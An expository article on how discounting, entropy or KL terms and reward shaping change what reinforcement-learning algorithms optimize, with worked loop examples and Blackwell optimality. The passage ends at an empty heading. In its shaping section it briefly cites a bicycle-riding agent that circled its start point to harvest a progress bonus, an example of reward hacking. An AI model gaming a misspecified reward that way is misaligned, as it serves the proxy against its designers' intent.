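# How discounting and other regularizers change what a learning algorithm optimizes

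## Rewards, returns and why a discount is added

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring in the most reward. A designer supplies the reward, which might be points in a game, packets delivered across a network, or a penalty for every hour a data centre runs too hot. The original objective is the quantity the designer wants to maximize, such as the total reward or the average reward per step. Learning algorithms often maximize a surrogate objective instead, because it is easier to handle. The most common surrogate uses discounting, which shrinks rewards more the further in the future they are. Others add a bonus for random behaviour (an entropy bonus) or a penalty for departing from a reference policy (a KL penalty). The best course of action under a surrogate can differ from the best one under the original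 objective, even in a very small example.

### Two loops

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a probability for each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

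*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) describes an MDP that can be solved by hand. The agent has a choice only in state 0, where going left gives a reward of 1 immediately and going right gives nothing for four steps, then 2 on the fifth. Suppose both choices lead back to state 0 after five steps, and the agent chooses again, forever. Always going left produces the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, repeated, while always going right produces 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, repeated. An agent with unlimited time should go right.

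### Three ways to add up the reward

A return boils a stream of rewards down to one number. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, set out three of them. Write π for the policy, s for the starting state, r_t for the reward on the step taken at time t (counting from 0) and E for the average over chance. The total reward, the average reward and the discounted return are then

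$$V_{\text{total}}(\pi,s)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\Big]$$

$$g(\pi,s)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\Big]$$

$$V_\gamma(\pi,s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1.$$

The total reward is the natural choice for an episodic task, one that ends, like a game of chess. In a continuing task, the total can be infinite or undefined. After k laps, the left loop has given a total reward of k and the right loop 2k. Both totals grow to infinity, so comparing them does not show which policy is better. If the rewards are instead +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever and has no limit.

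Dividing by the elapsed time removes the problem. The average reward, also called the gain, is 1/5 = 0.2 for left and 2/5 = 0.4 for right. But the gain is unaffected by anything that happens only finitely often, so an agent that acts badly for a thousand steps before settling into the right loop also has a gain of 0.4. Theorists usually model an episodic task as ending in a state that gives zero reward forever, and Dewanto and Gallagher point out that every policy then has a gain of zero.

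The discounted return weights the rewards by 1, γ, γ² and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ), so if no reward exceeds r_max in size, the return is finite and cannot exceed r_max/(1−γ) in size. Both early and late rewards affect it.

### The Bellman equation and why repeated updates settle

Finiteness alone would be a weak reason to discount, since the gain is finite too. A stronger reason lies in how algorithms compute a best policy. Most of them rest on the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the reward for the next step plus the discounted return from wherever that step leads. For the best policy it reads

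$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

The unknown V* appears on both sides of the equation. Value iteration, the textbook method, starts from any guess, substitutes it into the right-hand side to get the next guess, and repeats. B denotes one such update. Whether the guesses converge depends on γ.

Take two guesses v and w, and let d be the largest gap between them in any state. The rewards inside the bracket are the same for both. The remaining terms are averages of v and of w over the next states, and an average of gaps cannot exceed the largest gap, so for every action the two brackets differ by at most γd. If two lists differ by at most γd entry by entry, their largest entries also differ by at most γd. Hence

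$$\max_s\,|Bv(s)-Bw(s)|\;\le\;\gamma\,\max_s\,|v(s)-w(s)|.$$

Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a solution exists. There is only one, because a round would leave any two solutions unchanged while shrinking the gap between them, so the gap must be zero. Since V* is that solution, setting w = V* shows that after k rounds the error is at most γ^k times the error of the first guess, so the estimates converge to V* from any starting point.

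At γ = 1 this guarantee disappears. Adding a constant to every entry of a guess adds the same constant to the result of an undiscounted round, so the gap between the two guesses never closes. In the two-loop problem, undiscounted updates from a guess of zero raise the value of state 0 by 2 every five rounds, indefinitely. Naik and colleagues point to an average-reward algorithm, RVI Q-learning, that has a proof of convergence. But Dewanto and Gallagher explain that average-reward methods require knowing or assuming whether every policy ends up circulating in a single group of states or some policies allow several separate groups, which depends on transition probabilities that are unknown in a learning problem. The discounted theory works in either case.

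By the same inequality, the number of rounds needed to guarantee a tenfold cut in the error rises with the discount factor: 22 at γ = 0.9, 230 at 0.99 and about 2,300 at 0.999. A low discount factor is therefore more convenient, however much the designer values later rewards.

### The loops under a discount

The sum of the weights, 1/(1−γ), is also a rough measure of how far ahead a discounted return reaches, called the effective horizon. It is 2 steps at γ = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, chose discount factors whose effective horizons roughly double from one to the next, from 2 steps at 0.5 to 512 at 0.998.

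The horizon is a rule of thumb rather than a sharp cutoff. At γ = 0.99, 37 per cent of the total weight lies beyond step 100, and the remainder falls below one per cent only after 459 steps. A large enough reward can matter even if it arrives well past the horizon.

In both loops, each lap repeats the previous one five steps later, so it counts γ⁵ times as much. Always going left has a discounted return of 1/(1−γ⁵). Always going right has a discounted return of 2γ⁴/(1−γ⁵), because the first reward of 2 arrives four steps after the first step. The denominators are the same, so going right has the higher return only when 2γ⁴ exceeds 1. This requires γ above about 0.84, an effective horizon of a little over six steps.

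| γ | Effective horizon | Return, left | Return, right | Discounted optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.03 | 0.13 | left |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.49 | 1.22 | left |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.44 | 3.20 | right |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20.40 | 39.20 | right |

At γ = 0.8, value iteration converges to the unique solution of its equation, but the policy it returns earns half of the available reward forever. More computation does not help, because the algorithm already solves its equation correctly. Naik and colleagues conclude that for algorithms that act greedily on discounted values, the discount factor "actually changes the problem being solved".

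In the last row of the table, the returns multiplied by 1−γ are 0.204 and 0.392, close to the gains of 0.2 and 0.4. In a finite MDP, some policy is optimal at every discount factor close enough to one. This property is called Blackwell optimality, and here the policy that has it is to go right.

Raising γ does not always bring the discounted objective closer to the original one, so a correct policy at one discount factor is no evidence that a higher one will also give a correct policy. Samiei and colleagues give an example with two branches. Left gives an immediate reward of 10, while right gives 0, then 50, then −50. Left is better without discounting, since its total is 10 and the total for right is 0. With discounting, right is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A learner with γ = 0.1 correctly chooses left because it gives little weight to anything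 after the first reward. At γ = 0.6, the 50 counts for much more than the loss that follows it, so the learner incorrectly chooses right. At γ = 0.9, the two nearly cancel and the learner chooses left again.

### Three grades of change

How much harm a surrogate does depends on what it disturbs. It may change only the numbers and leave the ranking of policies alone. It may reorder the policies below the top while the best one stays best. Or it may change the best policy. (A ranking needs one number per policy, and a discounted return gives one per starting state; averaging over a stated distribution of starting states supplies the single number.)

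Adding a third loop shows all of this in one problem. This loop, "middle", gives a reward of 1.2 on the fifth step, for a gain of 0.24. Among the three policies that always repeat one loop, the average reward ranks right first, middle second and left last. The discounted return gives the same ranking when γ is above about 0.955, though its values are quite different. Between 0.84 and 0.955, right is still best, but left ranks above middle. Below 0.84, left is best.

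The reordering in that intermediate range is harmless if the algorithm is certain to find the best policy, but in large problems it rarely is. The neural network that represents the policy may be unable to express the best one, or training may stop early, and the outcome then depends on how the other policies are ranked. For example, if an agent could not learn the right loop, a discount factor of 0.9 would lead it to choose left, with a gain of 0.2, even though a policy with a gain of 0.24 was available.

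Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the same distinction for changes to the reward itself, with the discount factor held fixed. Two reward functions that rank all policies the same way must have the same optimal policies. The converse holds only in the trivial case of one state and two actions. In any larger problem, some pairs of reward functions have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

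Some changes to the rewards alter the returns without changing how policies rank. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant multiplies every return by that constant, so the ranking stays the same. Potential-based reward shaping is a less obvious example. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* because the hints designers add to sparse rewards can cause unintended behaviour. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the result, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a bicycle-riding agent that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained in 1998. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it drove in circles of 20 to 50 metres' radius around the starting point, collecting the bonus on every lap.

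The cure is to pay for differences in height, so to speak. Assign each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for a step from s to s′ the term

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

When the terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are summed with discounting along any path, the γΦ(s′) from each step cancels the −Φ(s′) from the next, which is discounted by one more factor of γ. Only −Φ of the starting state remains. Every policy's return from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change and near-optimal policies stay exactly as close to optimal as they were.

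In the two-loop problem with γ = 0.8, a potential of 1 on the first state inside the right loop and 0 everywhere else gives the agent a bonus of 0.8 for entering that loop. The next step brings a penalty of 1, which discounts to 0.8 and cancels the bonus. The agent gets an early signal, but going left remains optimal under the discounted objective. Because this kind of shaping does not change which policy is optimal, it cannot correct a discount factor that favours the wrong loop.

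*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) notes that in tasks that end, the final state must have potential zero. This condition rules out, for example, a constant bonus on every step. In a task that never ends, the bonus raises every return by the same amount and so doesn't change which policy is best, but in an episodic task it rewards the agent for delaying the end.

Shaping does affect learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without it that starts from different Q-values, which are estimates of what each action is worth. A good potential thus amounts to good initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko (2025) add in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the benefit depends on the initial Q-values and on the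 task's own rewards, so the guarantee about the best policy does not guarantee faster learning.

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies alike only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of shaping, positive scaling, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its expected value. A change that only has to preserve the best policies can also make inferior actions worse by any amount, but this requires knowing which actions are inferior. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that if an added term preserves the best policies for every possible underlying reward, it must preserve the entire ranking. One possible underlying reward is zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally good. They must remain equally good after the term is added, so the term gives every policy the same return and cannot change the ranking under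 any other reward.

These guarantees also hold only at the discount factor used in the shaping formula. If the potential in the right loop is raised from 1 to 6 and the shaping still uses γ = 0.8, the bonus on entry becomes 4.8 and the penalty one step later becomes 6. These still cancel at a discount factor of 0.8. But if someone keeps this shaped reward and raises the discount factor to 0.99, hoping for more far-sighted behaviour, the penalty is discounted only to 5.94, so shaping takes 1.14 from each lap of the right loop. The value of a lap falls from 1.92 to 0.78, below the 1 that left gives, and going left becomes optimal. With the unshaped reward, going right would be optimal at 0.99. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen for any two different discount factors, provided the agent's actions have some influence on where it goes next. The two factors can be arbitrarily close, since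 a large enough potential magnifies any difference between them.

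## Is the discount part of the goal or only a device?

Sometimes the designer values a reward less if it comes later. The discounted return is then the original objective. Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish these inherent discounts from artificial ones, which serve the algorithm and correspond to nothing in the task.

### Discounts that describe the task

The discount is most plainly part of the goal when the rewards are money. At an interest rate of i per step, 1/(1+i) invested now grows to 1 by the next step, so γ = 1/(1+i). An annual rate of 5 per cent gives a γ of about 0.952 if a step is a year and 0.996 if it is a month, so γ means little without the length of a step. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that raising γ from just 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant income by more than 10 per cent. Impatience can also justify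 a discount, though real impatience need not reduce a reward's value by the same proportion with each step of delay.

A third ground is the chance that the process ends. Suppose that after every step it stops with probability 1−γ, whatever the agent does, and pays nothing afterwards. The step at time t takes place only if the process has survived t chances to stop, which has probability γ^t. Write T for the number of steps that take place. Then

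$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\Big]=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Pr(T>t)\,\mathbb{E}[r_t]=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[r_t].$$

A robot with a 1 per cent chance of breaking down after each step lasts 100 steps on average, which is the effective horizon at γ = 0.99. Its expected undiscounted reward over its life equals the expected discounted return, at that γ, of the same robot if it never broke down. A designer who wants to maximize total reward over the robot's life should therefore use γ = 0.99.

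The equivalence holds only if the chance of a breakdown does not depend on the agent's behaviour. Dewanto and Gallagher note that a single γ may be inaccurate when termination depends on states or actions. If climbing stairs breaks the robot ten times as often as walking does, the survival probability, and therefore the discount, has to vary with the action.

### What consistent preferences require

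Pitis reaches a varying discount by another route, asking what form a rational designer's preferences must take. The things compared are prospects: a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. Four of the seven axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, and they guarantee a utility function U whose average ranks gambles between prospects. The other three concern plans:

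- Two policies that produce the same process from a state are equally good there.
- The ranking of two plans is the same before and after the agent takes the action with which both begin (dynamic consistency).
- Following one policy for n steps and then switching to another comes as close as one likes, for large n, to the utility of never switching (horizon continuity).

Dynamic consistency does most of the work. Fix a state s and an action a. Before the action, U ranks the plans Π that could follow it. Afterwards, the expected utility from the next state s′ ranks the same plans, and the two rankings must agree. Utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero point and their unit, so

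$$U(s,a\Pi)=R(s,a)+\Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(s',\Pi)\big].$$

The shift R acts as a reward and the change of unit Γ acts as a discount. The derivation does not require Γ to be the same for every state and action.

Pitis gives an example that no fixed discount can fit. A walker moves forever along a cliff with three parallel paths and can jump down one level at a time but never climb. The designer assigns a utility of 50 to staying on the high path forever, 0 to staying on the middle and 100 to staying on the low. Jumping from the middle path to the low one is worth 80 if done immediately and 70 if delayed by one step. Two consecutive jumps from the high path are worth 70 if begun immediately and 60 if delayed by one step. With one state per path and a fixed γ, the reward for a step must then be 70−80γ along the middle path and 60−70γ along the high one. These rewards make staying on the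 middle path forever worth 10 more than staying on the high path, at every γ, although the designer rates it 50 lower. All the utilities can be fitted if the discount varies, with Γ equal to 0.5 on the high path, 0.875 on the middle and 0.9 elsewhere.

Γ can exceed 1. Meyer in 1976 and Epstein in 1983 derived similar equations in which the factor could not exceed 1, because they required utility to be bounded for every imaginable sequence, including one action repeated forever in one state. Pitis objects that many such sequences cannot happen, and that a chess player, for example, need not evaluate playing e4 on every move. If the walker has a 50% chance of slipping off the high path at each step, a factor of 1.2 there still gives a finite utility, because the 50% chance of staying reduces the effective factor to 0.6.

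Pitis shows that for any fixed γ, some reward function makes the designer's best policy optimal. But the formula for it, R(s,a) = U\*(s,a) − γE[U\*(s′)], contains the optimal utilities U\*, so the designer must solve the problem before writing it down, and the resulting reward function can still reverse the order of inferior policies. Horizon continuity also assumes much of what is in dispute, since the average reward violates it. In the two-loop problem, going right for n laps and then left forever has a gain of 0.2 however large n is, while never switching has a gain of 0.4. The axioms therefore give a designer who cares about the average no reason to discount.

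Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, avoid that assumption. They start from preferences over finite histories and prefer one policy to another if it is at least as good at every length beyond some point. They add an axiom about delay to those of von Neumann and Morgenstern: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ. At γ = 1, one could test this axiom by asking a designer whether it matters which of two equally likely histories, one good and one poor, starts a step late. If it doesn't matter to the designer, the goal contains no discount. Total, average and discounted reward all fit this framework, and the preferences determine which applies.

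### Discounts added for convenience

A rougher test, which needs no axioms, is to ask whether and why the designer would object to a change in γ if the algorithm could find the best policy equally reliably at any γ. A pension fund would object because the new γ would misstate the interest rate, so the discount is part of its goal. The operator of a data centre would object only if the electricity bill went up, so the bill is the original objective and the discount is artificial. The test assumes equal reliability because a designer may also resist a higher γ for fear of unstable training, which is a concern about the algorithm rather than the goal.

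By this test, much of the discounting in published research is artificial. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) observes that most leading algorithms maximize a discounted sum while researchers judge them on total or average reward, and calls the discount a "crutch". *EVAL* (2025) describes it as a proxy for total episode reward. Dewanto and Gallagher note that researchers typically run their experiments for a fixed number of steps. If γ stood for a chance of termination, they would draw the number of steps at random.

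Some discounts are part goal and part device. If a robot breaks down with probability 0.001 per step, the original objective has a discount factor of 0.999. When its designer trains it at γ = 0.99, the further reduction is artificial.

### Is there a best policy to look for?

For continuing tasks, Naik and colleagues make a stronger charge than that the discount is artificial. They argue that discounted reinforcement learning "is not an optimization problem". Such a problem needs a set of candidates and a function that gives each candidate a number. The usual definition of a discounted optimum has no such function. It asks for a policy π\* that satisfies

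$$v^{\gamma}_{\pi^*}(s)\ \ge\ v^{\gamma}_{\pi}(s)\qquad\text{for every state } s \text{ and every policy } \pi,$$

where v is the discounted return from s. This compares whole lists of numbers. When one policy is higher in some states and lower in others, neither counts as better, so the definition gives only a partial order.

A partial order over policies is not a problem if the algorithm can represent every policy, because one of them is best in all states at once. A neural network of limited capacity may be unable to represent that policy. The algorithm should then find the best policy the network can represent, but a partial order may not identify one as best.

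A small invented example shows the difficulty. A machine spends one step starting up and then runs forever. Its controller can boost or hold steady. During start-up, boosting earns 4 and holding steady earns 0. While the machine runs, boosting earns 0 and holding steady earns 1. The controller cannot tell the two states apart, so it boosts with the same probability p in both. Its values are

$$v(\text{start-up})=4p+\frac{\gamma(1-p)}{1-\gamma},\qquad v(\text{running})=\frac{1-p}{1-\gamma}.$$

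At γ = 0.5 these are 1+3p and 2−2p. Increasing p helps in one state and hurts in the other, so no two of the controller's policies are comparable and none is best. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved in 1994 that this can happen, using a problem with four states, three distinguishable observations and a single decision (*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*).

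The policies are only partially ordered, but there can still be a best one. At γ = 0.9, the machine's values are 9−5p and 10−10p. Both are highest at p = 0, so always holding steady is the best policy available. Naik and colleagues say only that there is "usually" no best representable policy.

The premise about limited networks also depends on the task. A policy only has to choose the right actions, which can be easier than representing all the values correctly. In the example, one extra sensor would remove the problem. The premise is more plausible when there are too many states to list. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), which studies a pricing problem with a continuous state, cites the argument in support of maximizing average reward.

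### Averaging over the states a policy visits

The obvious repair is to turn the list into one number by averaging it over states, and the question is then which weights to use. One choice that Naik and colleagues propose is to weight each state by d_π(s), the long-run fraction of time that policy π itself spends there. Call the result J(π). The value of a state is its expected reward r_π(s) plus γ times the expected value of the next state, so

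$$J(\pi)=\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,r_\pi(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\Big[\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,P_\pi(s'\mid s)\Big]v^\gamma_\pi(s').$$

The first sum is the gain g(π). In the second, the bracket is the chance of being in s′ one step after drawing a state from d_π. Since d_π describes the long run, another step leaves it unchanged, and the bracket is simply d_π(s′). Hence J(π) = g(π) + γJ(π), or

$$J(\pi)=\frac{g(\pi)}{1-\gamma}.$$

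An agent that starts from its own long-run distribution expects the same reward at every step. Its expected discounted return is therefore its gain divided by a constant that is the same for every policy, so γ does not affect the ranking of policies. Naik and colleagues note that any other fixed set of discount weights with a finite sum would give the same ranking.

Discounted algorithms such as Q-learning do not maximize the average reward for every γ, because they never compute J. They compare actions by the discounted return from the current state, which does not account for how the choice changes the time spent in other states. In the two-loop problem at γ = 0.8, J is 1 for the left loop and 2 for the right. The return from state 0 is still higher for the left loop, because state 0 is the point in the right loop furthest from its reward. The other four states of the right loop are closer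 to the reward and count in J, but a greedy choice at state 0 compares only the returns from state 0. An algorithm could estimate the discounted values and then maximize J itself, and for that algorithm γ would be only a tuning parameter.

The identity assumes that each policy being evaluated has a single long-run distribution, whatever the starting state. Naik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, makes this assumption because a policy's average reward can otherwise depend on where it starts. Naik's example is a policy that earns 1 per step if it starts in one loop and −1 per step if it starts in another, with no way to move between them. The average reward then has a value for each starting state, and combining these values into one number requires weighting the starting states, as it does for the discounted return.

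### Value from the starting state

The main objection to the argument is that a valid objective function already exists, namely the expected discounted return from a fixed distribution of starting states. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) defines the discounted criterion this way, and Dewanto and Gallagher give it as the objective of discounted policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters directly. This objective assigns every policy one number, so any two policies can be compared, even if a network can sometimes only approach the maximum. The state-by-state definition, though usual for value-based methods, is therefore not the only one available.

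Naik and colleagues reject this objective for continuing tasks. They argue that it gives undue weight to the beginning of the agent's life, when the agent may never see its starting states again. The machine example supports their argument. From start-up with γ = 0.5, the objective is 1+3p, so the optimum is always to boost, which earns 4 once and then nothing. Holding steady is better only when γ exceeds 0.8.

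But this shows only that the objective is a bad one for the task; the objective still exists. The claim in the paper's title is true under the state-by-state definition but false under this one. The criticism that the objective is irrelevant also assumes that the discount is artificial. If the machine had a 50% chance of failing after each step, the extra weight on its first step would be correct, and boosting would be the best choice for a controller that could not tell the states apart.

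Naik and colleagues mostly exempt episodic tasks from this rejection, because the total reward of an episode already provides a number for comparing policies. Each episode also begins again from the starting states, so it is natural to weight a policy's values by how often each state starts an episode. This still leaves the question of whether γ itself is part of the goal. The exemption doesn't cover tasks with very long episodes, which Naik and colleagues call "episodic in name only". At γ = 0.99, the last 9,500 steps of a 10,000-step episode carry less than 1 per cent of the weight.

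Switching to average reward does not necessarily restore the designer's goal in an episodic task either. Dewanto and Gallagher add a state that sends the agent back to the start after each episode, so that the gain is no longer zero for every policy. On two test tasks, this version matched the performance of learning from total reward and learned faster. In general, though, maximizing the gain favors policies that finish episodes quickly. Suppose one policy earns 10 in an episode of ten steps and another earns 6 in three. Counting one step for the reset, the first has a gain of 10/11, or about 0.91, and the second has a gain of 6/4, or 1.5. An average-reward learner would therefore choose the second policy, even though a designer who wants the most reward per episode should choose the first.

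## The limit as the discount factor approaches one

A designer who needs an artificial discount can try to make it harmless by raising γ towards one. This works in problems with finitely many states and actions, where every policy that maximizes the discounted return also has the highest gain once γ is above some threshold. The result may not hold with infinitely many states. It goes back to David Blackwell's 1962 paper *Discrete dynamic programming*. In the abstract, Blackwell credited Howard's 1960 book with solving the discounted problem and called the undiscounted one "substantially more difficult". Blackwell treated γ = 1 as the limiting case of smaller discount factors.

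### Why the ranking settles

Blackwell's theorem is that every finite MDP has a Blackwell-optimal policy, one that is optimal at every discount factor close enough to one. At least one such policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives the standard two-step proof.

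The first step looks at one deterministic policy π and asks how its value depends on γ. Write r_π for the list of expected rewards under π, one per state, and P_π for the table of transition probabilities. The values satisfy v = r_π + γP_πv, an ordinary system of linear equations with the solution

$$v=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}r_\pi .$$

Cramer's rule gives each entry of the solution as one determinant divided by another. A determinant involves only multiplication and addition, and γ appears in the system only as a multiplier, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. For example, the returns of the left and right loops are both ratios with denominator 1−γ⁵.

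The second step compares two policies. The difference between two such ratios is also a ratio of polynomials, and it is zero only where its numerator is zero. A polynomial has finitely many roots unless it is zero everywhere, so from any given state, two policies tie either at every γ or at only finitely many. A finite MDP has finitely many states and deterministic policies, so there are finitely many of these isolated ties in total. Let γ̄ be the largest discount factor at which one occurs. Between γ̄ and one, the ranking of deterministic policies from each state does not change, so a deterministic policy that is optimal at any discount factor in that range remains optimal at every higher discount factor below one. Considering only deterministic policies is enough because at each γ some deterministic policy is at least as good as every other policy from every state.

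The polynomials matter because, without them, a comparison that appears to converge could keep reversing as γ approaches one. The difference in value between two policies in a finite MDP can change sign only finitely many times, unlike a function such as sin(1/(1−γ)), which changes sign infinitely often as γ approaches one.

In the three-loop problem, the last of these ties is the one between left and middle, so γ̄ is about 0.955.

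*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that the range of discount factors from 0 to 1 therefore splits into finitely many segments, each with a policy that is optimal throughout it. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that, for any even number of chosen discount factors, there is an MDP with only two policies whose optimal policy switches at those values. In their six-state example, the better action changes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The theorem guarantees a last switch but does not bound the discount factor at which it occurs.

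### Why the limit is the long-run average

The discounted return usually grows without bound as γ approaches one, so comparing it with the gain requires rescaling. Multiplying by 1−γ turns the return into a weighted average of the rewards, with weights (1−γ)γ^t that add up to one. Mathematicians call the limit of these averages an Abel mean. The gain is a Cesàro mean, which is the limit of the equally weighted average of the first T rewards as T grows. It isn't obvious that the two means should be equal, since the discounted weights always favour the earliest reward.

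Boone (2023), in *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?*, proves that it does by rewriting one average in terms of the other. Let A_n be the expected average of the first n rewards. Then

$$(1-\gamma)V_\gamma=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}(1-\gamma)^2\,n\,\gamma^{\,n-1}A_n .$$

This holds because nA_n is the running total after n steps, and the reward at time t is part of every running total from the (t+1)th onward. That reward's combined weight is therefore (1−γ)²(γ^t + γ^(t+1) + …), which equals (1−γ)γ^t.

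The weights on the A_n also add up to one, but they shift towards larger n as γ rises. The first ten running averages together have a weight of at most 55(1−γ)², which is 0.0055 at γ = 0.99 and 0.000055 at γ = 0.999. The total weight of the first thousand, or the first million, also becomes negligible when γ is close enough to one. Almost all the weight is then on later running averages, which converge to the gain under a fixed policy in a finite MDP.

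Taking the limit as γ approaches one can also assign a value to a sum of rewards that doesn't converge. If the rewards alternate +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, the discounted return is 1/(1+γ), which approaches 1/2. The undiscounted running totals alternate between 1 and 0, so their average also approaches 1/2.

### The second term

Two policies with the same gain can still differ at every discount factor. To find out how, subtract the gain g from each reward and add it back separately:

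$$V_\gamma(\pi,s)=\frac{g(\pi,s)}{1-\gamma}+\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\mathbb{E}[r_t]-g(\pi,s)\big).$$

The sum on the right is the discounted total of what the policy earns above or below its own long-run average. As γ approaches one, this sum approaches the relative value h(π,s). When the undiscounted running total of these excesses converges, h is its limit. When the running total oscillates, h is its long-run average, as with the alternating rewards. Hence

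$$V_\gamma(\pi,s)=\frac{g(\pi,s)}{1-\gamma}+h(\pi,s)+e_\gamma(\pi,s),\qquad e_\gamma\to 0 .$$

Dewanto and Gallagher trace this formula to Blackwell's 1962 paper.

In both loops, the running excess of reward over gain oscillates. Starting from state 0, the left loop earns 0.8 more than its gain on the first step and 0.2 less on each of the next four, so its running excess repeats the cycle 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0, which averages 0.4. The right loop's running excess repeats the cycle −0.4, −0.8, −1.2, −1.6, 0, which averages −0.8. At γ = 0.99, the formula without its last term gives 20 + 0.4 = 20.4 for the left loop and 40 − 0.8 = 39.2 for the right, which match the exact returns to two decimal places.

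The two terms also explain why a low discount factor favours the left loop. The right loop's higher gain puts it ahead by 0.2/(1−γ), but its lower relative value puts it behind by 1.2. The first difference outweighs the second only when the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), exceeds six steps. This estimate puts the crossing at γ ≈ 0.833, and the exact crossing is at 0.841.

If every policy ends up circulating in a single group of states, the first term is the same for every starting state, and it becomes much larger than the second as γ approaches one. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) illustrates this with an average reward of 1 and a γ of 0.99, where every state's value includes a constant 100. At γ = 0.999 the constant would be 1,000, but the differences between states' values, which an agent needs in order to choose its next move, would barely change.

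### An order of priorities

The remainder e_γ can be broken down further. It is convenient to replace γ with the interest rate ρ = (1−γ)/γ, which falls to zero as γ rises to one. For small enough ρ,

$$V_\gamma=(1+\rho)\Big[\frac{g}{\rho}+h+\rho\,y_1+\rho^2y_2+\cdots\Big].$$

A power series like this one, which begins with a negative power, is called a Laurent series. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) describes how each coefficient follows from the one before. The coefficient y_1 is the relative value the policy would have if the reward in each state were −h, y_2 is the relative value if the reward were −y_1, and so on.

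To compare two policies from the same state, we can subtract one series from the other. When ρ is small enough, the first term that does not cancel outweighs everything after it, so its sign decides which policy is better. *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) sets this out in a lemma. As in alphabetical order, each term matters only if all earlier terms are equal. A higher gain therefore outweighs any advantage in relative value and, when gains are equal, a higher relative value outweighs any advantage in y_1.

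Arthur Veinott built a graded family of criteria on this order in 1969, now known as sensitive optimality. A policy π* is optimal at level n, where n can be −1, 0, 1 and so on, if

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\frac{V_\gamma(\pi^*,s)-V_\gamma(\pi,s)}{(1-\gamma)^n}\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for every state } s \text{ and every policy } \pi .$$

At level −1, dividing by (1−γ)^(−1) means multiplying by 1−γ. Only the gains remain in the limit, so this level is average-reward optimality. Level 0 compares the returns themselves and adds the requirement that no policy with the same gain has a higher relative value. Each further level adds one more coefficient to the comparison. A policy is Blackwell optimal if and only if it is optimal at every level.

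Level 0 can be defined without a discount. Denardo and Miller (1968), in *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting*, studied a criterion of Veinott's that compares policies by the long-run average of their expected total rewards after one step, two steps and so on. For a fixed policy in a finite MDP, the average of the first N totals is g(N+1)/2 + h plus a remainder that vanishes as N grows. The criterion therefore ranks policies first by the gain g and then by the relative value h, as happens when the discount factor approaches one. Denardo and Miller proved that some policy whose choices depend only on the current state, not the time, is optimal by this criterion.

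Allamigeon and colleagues recall that in an MDP with N states, optimality up to level N−2 is enough for Blackwell optimality. When all transitions are deterministic and the rewards are whole numbers of limited size, they prove that the level needed grows no faster than the square root of N. An algorithm can also work directly on the coefficients, without choosing a γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe one such method, which solves 3(N+1) linear programs in sequence, but they knew of no available implementation.

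### What a vanishing discount adds

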